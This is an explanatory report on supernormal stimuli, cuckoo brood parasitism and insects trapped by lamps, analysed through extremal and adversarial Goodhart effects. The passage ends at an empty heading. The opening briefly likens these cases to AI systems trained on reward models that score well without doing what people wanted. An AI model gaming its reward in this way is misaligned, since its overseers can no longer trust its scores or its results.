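# Supernormal stimuli and brood parasites: how evolved proxies fail with and without an exploiter

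## Evolved proxies and the two ways they fail

A supernormal stimulus is an object or signal that draws a stronger response from an animal than the natural object for which the response evolved. A brood parasite is an animal, such as the common cuckoo, that leaves its young for other animals to raise. Both work because animals act on cues, and a cue can appear without the thing it normally accompanies. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) face a related problem. They often train systems with a reward model, a learned scoring function that stands in for human judgement, and a system can score well without doing what people wanted.

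A nesting bird can make two different errors of this kind. In experiments with dummy eggs, some birds have preferred an oversized dummy to an egg of their own. A reed warbler will often incubate and hatch an egg that a cuckoo has laid in its nest. In both cases, the object has the egg features the bird responds to, so the bird cares for something that will never be its offspring. No ancestor of the bird ever met an egg as large as the dummy, and no organism survives or reproduces by getting birds to sit on dummies. The cuckoo's egg, by contrast, resembles the host's because generations of hosts threw out cuckoo eggs that looked less like their own.

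### Why animals act on cues

Natural selection spreads genes for behaviour that leads to more surviving offspring, but an animal has to act before the outcome is settled. Robertson and Hutto (2006) start from this problem in *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*, where they explain bad habitat choices. They argue that the cues behind a choice are usually "at least one step removed" from the reason selection favoured it. They imagine an insect-eating bird that settles wherever the vegetation looks fresh and green. The bird cannot count insects that will only appear later in the season, but it can see which places are green now, and in an ordinary year those places have plenty of insects later.

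Greenness is then an evolved proxy, a cue that an animal acts on because it used to go with higher reproductive success. The receiver is the animal whose response to the cue is triggered or exploited by something else. The original is the real egg, chick or mate that an imitation resembles. Biologists usually call it the "model", but that word also refers to equations and AI systems.

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that any system with a complex goal faces three obstacles, which may explain why animals don't track reproductive success directly. First, the goal often can't be observed. A bird has no sense organ for relatedness or for the number of its future grandchildren. Second, prediction is imperfect, so no rule can account for every circumstance in which an animal will one day apply it. Third, the animal has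 to choose, so it must rank its options on a single scale, however many features of the world feed into that scale. The animal therefore relies on a proxy, which is a quantity it can perceive and compare.

Selection acts on a proxy only through the encounters that take place. Suppose the eggs of some species measure between 18 and 22 millimetres across, and that within this range the larger eggs hatch more often. One bird follows the rule "prefer the larger egg". Another follows the rule "prefer the larger egg, up to 22 millimetres". The two birds treat every egg they meet in the same way and raise equally many chicks, so selection cannot favour either rule. They would choose differently only if they met a larger egg, such as a 40-millimetre dummy. Which rule the species ends up with will depend on other things, perhaps on which is easier to build into a nervous system. A proxy that sometimes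 fails within the normal range can also persist, if a more accurate check would reduce breeding success more than the occasional mistake does.

When conditions change, an old cue can lead animals astray. *Ecological and evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002) introduced the term "evolutionary trap" for situations in which cues that once went with good outcomes no longer do, usually because people have suddenly altered the environment. In severe cases, animals can come to prefer the worst option available (Robertson and Blumstein, 2019). Robertson and Hutto's example of green vegetation shows that a change in either the outcome or the cue can break the link between them. If forest managers spray a wood with insecticide, the leaves look as good as ever but the food is gone. If the spray also makes the leaves glisten, the poisoned wood looks better than a healthy one, and birds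 will choose it first.

### What makes something an exploiter

An exploiter is an organism or process that gains from the receiver's error and changes in response to that gain. A bat that hunts moths around a street lamp gains from the moths' error but is not an exploiter, because its success does not make the lamp more attractive to moths. A cuckoo's success does change the stimulus. Cuckoo eggs vary in colour and markings, and hosts accept some and reject others. The accepted eggs produce the next generation of cuckoos, whose own eggs tend to resemble the accepted ones. After enough generations, the eggs match what hosts accept, without any cuckoo having compared eggs or intended to deceive.

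The absence of intention is even clearer in the case of weeds that have evolved to look like crop plants, which John and colleagues mention. A farmer who pulls out everything that looks like a weed spares the few that look like the crop, and those set seed. Only the farmer has an intention, and the result is the opposite of what the farmer wants. Any procedure, living or not, that keeps the variants that trigger an error and discards the rest can have the same effect as a plan.

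The dummy egg is hard to classify under this definition. A bird that prefers an oversized dummy is the standard example of a proxy failing without an exploiter, and nobody lives off the bird's mistake. But an experimenter made the dummies in several sizes and patterns, watched which ones the birds preferred, and may well have used the results to design the next set. The birds' responses therefore guided a search. The experimenter does not gain from the error itself, though, since the experiment is informative whether the bird accepts the dummy or ignores it. It seems best to count the dummy as a failure without an exploiter, while remembering that it shows how strong a response somebody could find by searching. A street lamp that attracts moths is a clearer example of a failure that no search produced, because nobody tuned the lamp to their eyes.

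### Extremal and adversarial Goodhart

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once somebody relies on them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law runs: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate several mechanisms that travel under this one name. In their notation a regulator cares about a goal G(s), which has some value in each state s of the world, but can act only on a proxy M(s). In the simplest case the regulator accepts every state in which M(s) reaches some threshold c. For a nesting bird, the states are objects it might sit on, M is the strength of its response to each, and G is what sitting there would add to its reproductive success. ("Goal" is shorthand here. A bird need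 not represent reproductive success in order to behave as though it pursued it.)

"Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" distinguishes four kinds of Goodhart effect. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting the highest scores also selects for noise that raised them, and the goal predictably falls short of the score. In extremal Goodhart, selection for the proxy reaches a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, the regulator's intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal, as when a teacher raises test results by altering the marks. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different goals causes that link to break.

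Animals' errors over cues probably include all four, but the dummy and the cuckoo's egg turn on the extremal and the adversarial kinds. Manheim and Garrabrant write one form of the extremal effect, a change of regime, as

G = M + x when M ≤ a, and G = M + y when M > a.

Let a be the response that the largest real egg draws, and let y be a large negative number. Choosing the object with the highest M serves the bird well up to a, but is disastrous just beyond it. This failure requires that something put an object with an unnaturally high M within reach, and that the bird pick it because it always takes the highest M on offer. Not every evolutionary trap fits this pattern. The wood with glistening leaves does, but the wood that forest managers sprayed without changing its appearance does not, because its G is ruined while its M is ordinary.

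Their simplest adversarial model has two parties, a regulator and an agent. The regulator's proxy is M_R = G_R + X, where X is unrelated to the regulator's goal, G_R. The agent knows what the regulator will select for, and selects beforehand for M_A = G_A · X, the product of its own goal and X. If X averages zero, M_A is uncorrelated with G_A over the full set of states. But the regulator then accepts only states with high M_R, many of which score high because X is high. Among those states, a high M_A does go with a high G_A, so the regulator's selection now serves the agent's goal. In a warbler's nest, X would be the pigment and speckling of an eggshell, which a cuckoo can produce about as well as a warbler can. Selection on cuckoos favours a warbler-like shell with a cuckoo embryo inside, and the warbler helps the cuckoo reproduce by accepting eggs that look familiar.

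That model applies to cuckoos only if we drop the assumption that the agent knows the regulator's metric. A cuckoo lineage's only information about the metric comes from past acceptances and rejections, which affected which eggs hatched. This is enough, because the mathematics requires only that X and G_A come to occur together.

Extremal and adversarial failures require different kinds of stimulus. A dummy egg works because its value on the cue is beyond the natural range, and it can be crude in every respect that the bird ignores. A cuckoo's egg may have an M well within the normal range for warbler eggs and still lower the warbler's fitness. The two failures also differ in what happens after the animal adapts. Lamps will not change if moths evolve to ignore them, but selection on cuckoos will become stricter if warblers become stricter about which eggs they accept.

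Still, the categories overlap. Manheim and Garrabrant allow that an adversary may do its damage by creating extremal effects, and a parasitic chick that begged more intensely than any host chick would be both a supernormal stimulus and an exploit. Whether an exploiter is behind a stimulus therefore depends on what shaped it, not on how strong or strange it is.

### Proxy failure in biology

John and colleagues call any divergence between a proxy and its goal, partial or complete, "proxy failure", and they argue that the same mechanism operates in bureaucracy, addiction, machine learning and evolution. In their scheme, a regulator selects or rewards agents according to a proxy. For example, a peahen is a regulator, peacocks are the agents, the tail is the proxy and the quality of her offspring is the goal. In this report's terms, the regulator is the receiver, and an agent that gains from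 the regulator's errors is an exploiter.

On this account, a proxy comes under pressure to fail when the agents' fortunes depend on it and the system is complex enough that some causes raise the proxy without serving the goal. Selection then shifts agents towards those causes, especially since they often require fewer resources. For example, females of many fish and bird species prefer redder males. Biologists often take the red of carotenoid pigments as an honest sign of a male's condition, because it requires resources or depends on his metabolism. But some male fish make other red pigments that may require fewer resources, and some male birds have feather structures that make the same amount of pigment look more intense. Females cannot always tell what produces the red.

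When receivers respond by demanding more, or by adding new criteria, John and colleagues call the result the proxy treadmill. They suggest that primate mothers originally used luteinizing hormone early in pregnancy as a sign that an embryo was viable. Embryos then evolved chorionic gonadotropin, which mimics that hormone. Mothers came to require more of it, embryos produced enormous quantities, and mutations accumulated that keep it in circulation for longer.

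Some of John and colleagues' biological cases are less convincing than others. They report a 1920 observation of 18 newborn opossums competing for 13 teats, and note that marsupial young are born with exceptionally strong forearms. They infer that a weak infant with strong arms will beat a healthier rival, so the mother's test of quality fails. But they give no measurement showing that the winners make worse offspring, so the race might still be a good test of quality. They acknowledge that the idea that greater complexity makes proxy and goal less likely to coincide is a hypothesis that has not been rigorously tested, and that they do not know what a formal model of the unified mechanism would look like. They also list forces that limit failure. The main one is selection on the regulators themselves, since a female who falls for every false signal leaves fewer descendants.

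Most of their examples differ from the cuckoo in how much the two parties' interests overlap, which affects how badly a proxy can fail. A warbler and the cuckoo in its nest share almost no interests, while mates share many, as do a mother and her embryo. A male whose red pigment takes little effort to produce may still father healthy chicks, so the proxy keeps some of its value.

The article's short passage on environments is its most useful for comparing failures with and without an exploiter. A proxy can reflect only the finite set of environments that shaped it, while the possible future environments are endless, so even random change should tend to make the proxy and the goal diverge. Optimisation for the proxy also steers the search towards environments where they diverge. If that is right, an exploiter should find errors that would hardly ever turn up by chance.

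### Three measures of precision

Three separate measures describe how closely an exploiter fits its receiver: fidelity, specificity and success rate. Fidelity is how close an imitation comes to the original as the receiver perceives it. For colour, biologists often express the distance in just-noticeable differences (JNDs), calculated from the sensitivity and noise of the receiver's own colour receptors. Below about 1 JND, the receiver should be unable to tell two colours apart. Human eyes are a poor guide to how colours look to birds, because birds also see ultraviolet light. Specificity is how narrow a range of receivers an exploit works on. Success rate is the share of encounters in which the receiver makes the error.

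Fidelity, specificity and acceptance rate need not rise together. Suppose one parasite lays plain white eggs in the nests of fifty species, none of which ever removes a strange egg. Its fidelity and specificity are low, but its acceptance rate is 100%. Another parasite uses a single host species and lays eggs that differ from the host's by only 1.5 JND. This host inspects its clutch closely and throws out half of the parasite's eggs. The second parasite has much higher fidelity and specificity, but hosts accept its eggs half as often.

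## Why animals prefer exaggerated stimuli

The best-known supernormal stimulus is a giant egg. Niko Tinbergen, a Dutch zoologist, studied which features of an object trigger an animal's response. In one test, he let an oystercatcher choose which of three eggs to incubate. The smallest was the normal size for the species, and the bird chose the largest. *Spectacular phenomena and limits to rationality in genetic and cultural evolution* (Enquist, Arak and colleagues, 2002) reprints a picture of the test as an example of bias in animals' responses. The picture shows one bird making one choice, so it doesn't establish how often oystercatchers choose the largest egg, or how large an egg can get before they ignore it.

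Tinbergen's student Gerard Baerends worked on a much larger scale. The University of Groningen's museum page *Baerends' eggs* describes about two hundred dummy eggs that he decorated with different patterns, along with glass, square and giant ones. He and his students took them to a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. In the tests that Baerends and Rudolf Drent published in 1982, the researchers put two dummies on the rim of a herring gull's nest and recorded which one the gull rolled in first. The gulls tended to choose larger-than-normal dummies over normal-sized ones. A green background and more speckles also made a dummy more attractive, and an advantage in one feature could make up for a disadvantage in another.

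Earlier tests had suggested that colour, apart from red, hardly mattered to gulls. Tinbergen (1948) reported in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* that blue, yellow, black and white eggs were equally good at getting herring gulls to incubate. But a gull given a bright red wooden egg of the right size and shape repeatedly began to sit down and then stopped to peck at it.

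### Gull chicks and the red patch

Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at a red patch on the lower half of their parent's yellow bill. Tinbergen describes a 1937 test in which Friedrich Goethe showed newly hatched chicks two stuffed gull heads, one with the natural patch and one with the patch painted yellow to match the bill. Two chicks he had taken from a nest pecked 66 times at the first head and 26 times at the second.

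Tinbergen then varied the colour of the patch, and biologists often cite his experiment as proof that chicks prefer red. In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) point out that in his original data the chicks pecked more at a model with a black patch than at one with a red patch. Tinbergen had shown the red-patched model more often than the others. He later decided that this had distorted the result and adjusted his figures, but he never ran the experiment with equal showings.

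ten Cate and colleagues ran both versions, using replicas of his models. When they showed the red-patched model more often, as Tinbergen had, it was not the favourite, because the chicks lost interest in it disproportionately fast. When they showed every model equally often, red came first and the order of the others stayed the same. Tinbergen's correction was therefore about right, although he had no data to support it when he made it.

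The natural stimulus is a red patch, but gull chicks responded more strongly to an exaggerated version, a thin red rod with three white bands, than to an accurate model of a gull's head.

### Female sticklebacks and oversized males

The three-spined stickleback is a small fish whose males turn red underneath in the breeding season and court females by swimming in circles. Rowland (1989), in *Mate choice and the supernormality effect in female sticklebacks (Gasterosteus aculeatus)*, measured how strongly females prefer oversized males. He hung two dummy males from opposite ends of a motorized beam that moved both in identical circles. One dummy was 50 millimetres long, a normal size for the population. The other had the same proportions but was 75 millimetres long, 25% longer than the largest males there.

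Twenty-seven females approached the dummies, and Rowland timed how long each female followed each dummy during a ten-minute trial. On average they followed the smaller one for 35 seconds and the larger one for 78 seconds. Of the 27 females, 24 spent more time following the larger dummy, but nearly all of them followed both.

Rowland then looked for a measurement of the dummies that predicted this split. Across the females, each extra second following the small dummy went with about 2.06 extra seconds following the large one (95% confidence interval 1.77 to 2.35). The large dummy was 1.5 times as long as the small one and had 3.35 times its volume, and both ratios fall outside that interval. Its outline covered 2.12 times the area from the side and 2.13 times from the front, both inside the interval. Females may therefore judge a male by how much of their view he fills, although one pair of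 dummies cannot rule out some other measure with a similar ratio.

The experiment compared finless dummies with each other. It shows that enlarging a crude model of a male makes it more attractive, but not that females would prefer the enlarged dummy to a living male. Rowland also describes G. E. E. Moodie's study of living fish from the Queen Charlotte Islands in Canada. Females from a population whose males averaged 51 millimetres preferred males from a neighbouring population, where males averaged 80 millimetres.

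It is also unclear whether a female who prefers a very large male is making a mistake. Rowland suggests that predators may catch large males less often, so their young are less likely to lose their father's care, and that sons may inherit their father's size. The females did make a mistake by courting epoxy dummies, but they made it with both dummies, not just the larger one.

### How a crude dummy can beat the original

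Tinbergen argued that an inborn response depends on only a few features of an object, which he called sign stimuli. Territorial robins, for example, attacked a tuft of red breast feathers but ignored a complete stuffed young robin whose breast was still brown. Male sticklebacks always courted a crude dummy with a swollen belly, like an egg-filled female's, but showed little interest in a dead stickleback with a flat belly.

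The effects of these features add up. Male grayling butterflies chase passing females, and they respond most to a dark object that flutters close by. Tinbergen and his colleagues found that a white model gliding past drew few chases, and that painting it dark or making it flutter increased the response equally. Tinbergen called this adding of effects the rule of heterogeneous summation, and compared it to several streams filling one reservoir, where only the total water level matters.

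If cues add up in this way, one exaggerated cue can compensate for several missing ones. Suppose a bird scores eggs on size, colour and speckling, and a good natural egg gets 10 points for each. An unspeckled dummy of the wrong colour gets no points for colour or speckling, but it still beats the natural egg if it gets more than 30 points for size. This requires the size score to keep rising beyond the natural range, and the additive rule does not explain why it should.

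### Generalisation and peak shift

No animal can have a separate response for every stimulus it might meet. Enquist and colleagues give the example of an animal with only 1,000 receptors, each either on or off. It could receive 2^1000 different patterns, whereas estimates of the human brain's storage capacity range from 2^33 to 2^52 bits. An animal therefore has to respond to a new stimulus according to how closely it resembles familiar ones, which psychologists call generalisation. A pigeon rewarded for responding to a tone of one pitch will also respond to other tones, but less as they get further from the original. A graph of these responses is called a generalisation gradient, and in this case it peaks at the familiar tone and falls on either side.

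*A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003) reviewed such gradients in insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, and found two main shapes. When a change rearranges the stimulation reaching the sense organs without altering its total amount, the response peaks close to the familiar stimulus, and no new stimulus draws a much stronger response. When a change alters the intensity of stimulation, the response often keeps rising beyond the familiar range, so some new stimuli draw a considerably stronger response than any familiar one. Size probably works like intensity, since a larger egg at the same distance stimulates more of the eye. This would fit Rowland's finding that females divided their time according to the area of each dummy.

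Animals can also come to prefer more extreme stimuli by learning what to avoid. If researchers reward an animal for responding to one stimulus but not to a similar one, its strongest response often moves past the rewarded stimulus, away from the unrewarded one, an effect called peak shift. The usual explanation is that responding spreads outwards from the rewarded stimulus and inhibition spreads outwards from the unrewarded one, in overlapping gradients. *Making Decisions under Ambiguity* outlines this explanation in a review of tests of animal emotion.

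Suppose an animal gets food for choosing objects of size 5 and nothing for choosing objects of size 4. In the invented numbers below, the excitation and inhibition gradients have the same shape, but the inhibition gradient is 60% as high.

| Size of object | 4 (unrewarded) | 5 (rewarded) | 6 (new) | 7 (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responding | 80 | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| Inhibition | 60 | 48 | 24 | 6 |
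| Difference | 20 | 52 | 56 | 34 |

The animal now prefers size 6, which it has never encountered. Size 6 is slightly too large to draw the full response, but it is also further in size from the object that brought no food, so it draws less inhibition. Above size 6, responding falls faster than inhibition, which limits the preference. *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution* (Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj, 2005) describes peak shift as a directional but limited preference for unusual stimuli.

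The effect can be weak. *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* reports that bumblebees visited a new stimulus just beyond the rewarded one about as often as the rewarded one itself. The overlapping gradients also seem to explain the effect only partly. They imply a larger shift when the two training stimuli are close together, because the inhibition then overlaps more with the rewarded stimulus. But in *Generalization of color by chickens*, chicks that had learned to tell similar colours apart showed a smaller shift than chicks that had learned an easier distinction.

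Ghirlanda and Enquist found no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal stimulation. The generalization gradients looked much the same whether animals had learned a response or inherited it. For an inherited response, the failures of ancestors play the role of unrewarded trials. This similarity suggests a common explanation, but it does not show that the same neural process produces both kinds of gradient.

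### Why selection does not remove the preference

Enquist and colleagues write that selection does not act on responses to appearances that are not in use, so mutation and chance can alter them freely. But this alone doesn't explain why exaggeration so often increases the response, because it would predict that some species prefer giant eggs while others ignore or fear them.

Staddon (1975), in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, proposed that the preference comes from an asymmetry in past selection. Undersized eggs and small round objects turn up around nests, and a bird that incubated them instead of its own eggs would have left fewer offspring. Selection therefore weakened the response to small objects. Giant eggs did not occur, so no bird lost offspring by preferring them. If the nervous system also generalises smoothly across sizes, the response will rise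 from small objects to normal eggs and may keep rising for larger ones, because selection has never weakened the response to them.

Rowland applies similar reasoning to sticklebacks. A female that prefers very large males might court a fish of the wrong species, but larger species were almost absent from the marsh pools where he caught his fish. He suggests that this may be why the preference was so strong. If so, it should be weaker where sticklebacks live alongside larger fish that resemble them, and comparing populations would test this. Rowland studied only one population and proposed his explanation after finding the preference.

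### Why an ideal egg detector can prefer giants

A preference for giant eggs can arise even in a bird that makes the best possible use of past experience. Suppose the bird sees only the size of an object, x, and has to judge whether it is an egg. In units of some convenient length, eggs follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, written N(2,1). Other objects near the nest follow N(0,1), where 0 is simply their average size on this scale. The best evidence that size can provide is the log-likelihood ratio, the natural logarithm of how much more probable that size is for an egg than for a non-egg:

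log-likelihood ratio = −(x − 2)²/2 + x²/2 = 2x − 2.

The score rises linearly with size, so an average egg scores 2 and an object of size 6 scores 10. Eggs of size 6 are extremely rare, at four standard deviations above the average egg, but non-eggs of that size are rarer still, at six standard deviations above their own average. The object is therefore about 22,000 times as probable under the egg distribution as under the non-egg distribution. If the bird has to choose between the average egg and this object, it will choose the larger one, because the score measures how clearly an object differs from non-eggs, not how closely it resembles a typical egg.

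Now suppose that the non-eggs vary more, with a standard deviation of 2 and the same mean. The ratio becomes

log-likelihood ratio = −3x²/8 + 2x − 2 + ln 2,

which rises to a peak at a size of about 2.67 and then falls.

| Size of object | Score when non-eggs have standard deviation 1 | Score when non-eggs have standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (average egg) | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 2.67 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
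| 4 | 6.0 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 10.0 | −2.8 |

The giant is now about 17 times as probable under the non-egg distribution as under the egg distribution, so the bird should reject it. The eggs are the same as before, but about one non-egg in 44 is now larger than size 4, compared with about one in 30,000 before. The bird still prefers an egg somewhat larger than average, as in peak shift, but because of its past experience with large non-eggs, it no longer accepts the giant.

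The example assumes that the bird knows both distributions exactly, even at sizes it has never encountered, which no real animal does. A different assumption about rare, large non-eggs could reverse the preference for giants without noticeably changing how the bird treats ordinary objects.

Experience can also close such gaps within one lifetime. Tinbergen describes A. Seitz's experiments on a cichlid fish, in which males raised alone would court even a silvery ball. Males raised with their own species courted only living females and ignored even accurate dummies. Both kinds of male still attacked crude dummies of a rival, so experience had made courtship more selective but not fighting.

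### Neural networks with preferences nobody selected for

In 1993, Enquist and Arak tested whether exaggerated preferences would appear in artificial neural networks, computer models in which connected units turn an input into a response. They evolved small networks to recognise simple images of a long-tailed bird and reject other images, by changing the connections at random and keeping the versions that discriminated best. Some of the evolved networks responded more strongly to even longer tails, although the procedure had never selected for this.

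An even simpler network shows one way this can happen. Imagine six light-sensitive cells in a row, each with a positive or negative weight, and a response equal to the sum of the weights of the active cells. Eggs always cover the first four cells, and non-eggs cover only the first two. Selection for responding more strongly to eggs than to non-eggs will make the weights of cells three and four add up to a positive number. Neither kind of object covers cells five and six, so their weights can take any value. A giant egg covers all six cells, so the network will respond more strongly to it than to a normal egg if the last two weights add up to a positive number. With random weights, this will happen about half the time. It will happen more often if neighbouring cells tend to have similar weights, as they would in a system that generalises smoothly.

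A 2019 review of mating preferences, *Endless forms of sexual selection*, says these network models suggest "inevitable signal recognition biases". Some bias is probably inevitable, since no finite set of examples can fix the response to every possible image. But a bias towards exaggeration is not inevitable, because it depends on which images the network had to reject, as the egg calculation shows, and on how the network generalises. The networks also show only what a simple recognition system can do. Enquist and Arak did not build theirs to match the visual system of any particular bird.

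### How precise the dummies are

These dummies are poor imitations. Rowland's fish had foil eyes and no fins, and he judged their colours by human eye, without calculating how different they would look to a stickleback. Most of the differences did not matter because the response depends on only a few features, but the dummy has to get those features right. Male sticklebacks attack a model with a red belly much more readily than one with a red back, so the position of the red matters as well as its presence. Some exaggerations also trigger a competing response, such as the pecking that interrupted the gulls on their red eggs.

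The responses are also not very specific. Tinbergen notes that gulls and many other ground-nesting birds will try to incubate rounded objects of widely varying size and colour, so a dummy that works on one species may well work on several. A supernormal stimulus can have a high success rate, but it need not monopolise the response. In Rowland's experiment, females spent about 69% of their total following time with the oversized male dummy and the rest with the normal-sized one.

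Ghirlanda and Enquist observe in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* that most changes to a familiar stimulus make animals respond less, so an experimenter who wants a stronger response has to find the changes that increase it. Baerends did this by making and comparing many dummy eggs. A dummy improves only if an experimenter changes it, but the exaggerated begging of cuckoo chicks can become more effective over generations because chicks that get more food are more likely to survive and reproduce.

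The preference that Rowland measured can also benefit living males. If females already favour males larger than any in the population, a male that grows larger than the others will attract more females, and his sons may inherit his size. Rowland concludes that male traits could become more extreme in this way without any change in what females prefer, until the metabolic or ecological disadvantages of a larger body stop the process. Researchers have used computer models to study what happens when signals and receivers' responses evolve together.

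## Artificial light and other traps that nobody set

People have trapped insects with lights since at least Roman times, but biologists still disagree about why it works. One theory is that insects mistake a light for a gap in the foliage and fly towards it to escape. Another is that they navigate by the moon. The moon is so far away that an insect keeping it at a constant angle travels in a straight line, but an insect that treats a nearby lamp the same way can spiral into it. Other theories are that lamps attract insects with their heat or dazzle them. Owens and Lewis (2018), in *The impact of artificial light at night on nocturnal insects*, note that these theories work better for some species than for others.

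In *Why flying insects gather at artificial light*, Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues (2024) proposed a different explanation and tested it with three-dimensional recordings of insects in flight. A flying insect has to know which way is up. For as long as insects have flown, the sky has been the brightest part of their surroundings, even at night, so an insect that kept its back to the brightest region stayed upright. This behaviour is called the dorsal light response, and most flying insects have some form of it. Small insects especially need such a cue because they cannot glide, and most of their other balance senses detect how fast the body is rotating rather than its orientation.

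### What a lamp does to a flying insect

Fabian and colleagues filmed wild insects at night in Costa Rica, using two high-speed cameras and infrared light that the insects probably could not see. In 477 short recordings, they saw three unusual flight patterns. Some insects orbited the lamp with their bodies banked towards it. Others climbed steeply as they flew away from it, lost speed and stalled. Insects that passed over a lamp often flipped upside down and dived to the ground.

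The dorsal light response, in which an insect turns its back towards the light, can explain all three. A flapping insect pushes itself in a nearly fixed direction relative to its body, upwards from its back and a little forwards, so it steers by tilting. If it rolls its back towards a lamp as it flies past, its lift pulls it sideways into a circle. If the lamp is behind it, the response raises its head, and it climbs until it stalls. If the lamp is below, the response turns it upside down.

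| Lighting | Recordings | Recordings with at least one of the three patterns |
|---|---|---|
| No lamp | 41 | 3 |
| Ultraviolet bulb pointing down | 125 | 123 |
| Ultraviolet bulb pointing up | 83 | 69 |
| Ultraviolet tube | 127 | 119 |
| Ultraviolet tube shining up at a white sheet overhead | 55 | 8 |

The recordings include ten orders of insects (groups such as beetles or flies), but 387 of the 448 recordings that the researchers sorted by order show moths or butterflies, and three orders appear in only one recording each. The researchers acknowledge that judging the patterns by eye was somewhat subjective.

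In more exact laboratory measurements, the researchers glued small reflective markers to the backs of moths and dragonflies and tracked how the insects tilted as they flew around a lamp in a tent two metres wide. Let θ be the angle, seen from above, between the direction in which an insect's back leans and the direction of the lamp. The researchers' tilt index is the average of cos θ, which is 1 if the back always leans straight towards the lamp and −1 if it always leans straight away. The index was between 0.79 and 0.84 for the two kinds of dragonfly and two kinds of moth they compared, but only 0.17 for common darter dragonflies flying in the dark. Near the lamp, the insects mostly flew at right angles to its direction and seldom straight at it.

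If insects crash because they mistake the lamp for the sky, a lamp that lights up a surface above them should do no harm. The researchers tested this by hanging a white sheet about 2.5 metres above the ground and shining an ultraviolet tube up at it. Insects flew along underneath without gathering at the tube. The median tortuosity of their flights (the length of the path divided by the distance between its ends, so 1 is a straight line) was 1.21 under the sheet, compared with 3.21 near a point source. When the researchers laid the sheet on the ground and lit it from above, insects tumbled and crashed into it.

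Another test distinguished this explanation from navigation by the moon. An insect using a lamp as a compass should keep it on the same side of its body. The researchers set up two lamps and switched from one to the other while insects were circling. In 37 recordings an insect began to orbit the new lamp, and in 25 of these it reversed direction, so the light was now on its other side. A simulated insect with the dorsal light response reproduced all three flight patterns and stayed near the lamp, whereas one without it flew away. The simulation shows that the reflex is enough to trap an insect, but other mechanisms may also contribute.

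Some insects did not respond in this way. Fruit flies (*Drosophila*) flew normally whether ultraviolet light came from above or below, while every other small insect tested lost control when the light came from below. Three oleander hawkmoths also flew level over a lamp in the laboratory, with a tilt index of 0.24. Outdoor lamps do catch this species, and Fabian and colleagues cannot explain the difference. They also do not know why insects don't tilt towards the moon when it is low in the sky.

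### Why a lamp is not a supernormal stimulus

If Fabian and colleagues are right, an insect circles a lamp because its evolved proxy for "up" is the direction of the brightest region. The correction it makes using this proxy normally keeps it upright at night, but goes in the wrong direction when a lamp is beside or below it. On this account, the insect is not flying towards something it prefers, unlike a gull, which responds more strongly to an oversized egg than to a normal one.

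This is still a form of extremal Goodhart, because the insect treats the brightest direction as up and a lamp puts the brightest point where it never used to be. But the failure depends on where the light is, and extra brightness may add little once the lamp outshines the sky. *Reducing the fatal attraction of nocturnal insects* (2024) describes a field test of road lights that fits this explanation. Dimming ordinary lights to a fifth of their brightness did not significantly change the number of insects they attracted, but lights with shields and a narrower beam attracted hardly more than unlit ones. If insects preferred brighter lights as gulls prefer larger eggs, the dimmer lights should have attracted fewer. The test is not conclusive, though, because a shield also makes a lamp harder to see from a distance, and stronger dimming might have reduced the numbers.

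Popular accounts sometimes mix the new explanation with the old one about the moon. Pilcher (2026), in *Moths may not actually be attracted to lights after all, say scientists*, calls the dorsal light response the most compelling theory, but takes the brightest part of the sky to be the moon. The response also works on moonless nights, because the whole sky is brighter than the ground.

### Do lamps attract insects from a distance?

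Fabian and colleagues filmed insects within a metre or two of a lamp, so their experiments do not show how the insects got there. Degen, Storms and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding light with harmonic radar*, released male moths one at a time in the centre of a ring of six streetlights, each 85 metres away, and tracked them by radar. Only 4% flew to a light, though the researchers had expected most to do so. That is probably two moths out of 50, the count Fabian and colleagues report for what seems to be an early version of the same experiment.

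By a rough calculation, the lamps could have produced this result by capturing only insects that passed within about 1.8 metres. The ring is about 534 metres around, so if the moths flew straight out in random directions, 4% of them would cross it that close to one of the six lamps. Two moths are far too few to estimate the distance reliably, but the experiment gives little support to the idea that streetlights draw moths in from across a field.

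The lights did affect the moths in other ways. Their flights became more winding outside the lit area, and lappet moths tended not to cross the ring of lights when the moon was not available as a cue. The dorsal light response does not obviously explain why they didn't cross. Light can also affect navigation independently of that response. *Skyglow-Induced Luminance Gradients Influence Orientation in a Migratory Moth* (2025) reports that moths on moonless autumn nights headed north-east, towards the darkest part of the sky, when they should have been migrating south. Indoors, moths of the same species also headed for the darker side, and changed direction when the researchers moved it.

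One result from 2025 fits less well with the claim that insects rarely fly straight at a lamp. *Phototaxis Characteristics of Lymantria xylina* reports that 45 of 133 male moths flew directly towards the lamp in indoor tests, compared with one of 121 females that were not laying eggs. A reflex for staying upright should be useful to both sexes, so it can't explain this difference by itself, although the females may have flown less. The tests recorded where the moths went but not how they tilted, which a direct test of the reflex would also have to measure.

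Gollo (2026) raises a more fundamental objection in *Why are insects attracted to light?*, arguing that flying towards light is an adaptive way for insects to find mates because it lines up their flights with the scents that potential mates release. Gollo simulated a population in which some insects headed for light and others did not. When the insects slipped a lot in flight, the light-seekers replaced the others in over 90% of runs. Without the directional advantage, each type won about half the time, as expected by chance. This control makes a programming error less likely, but it also shows that the result depends on an advantage that Gollo built into the model. No one has yet tested the hypothesis on real insects, and a search for mates does not obviously explain why they flip upside down over a lamp. If Gollo is right, though, insects do seek light, and a lamp could be a supernormal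 stimulus after all.

### Beer bottles and solar panels

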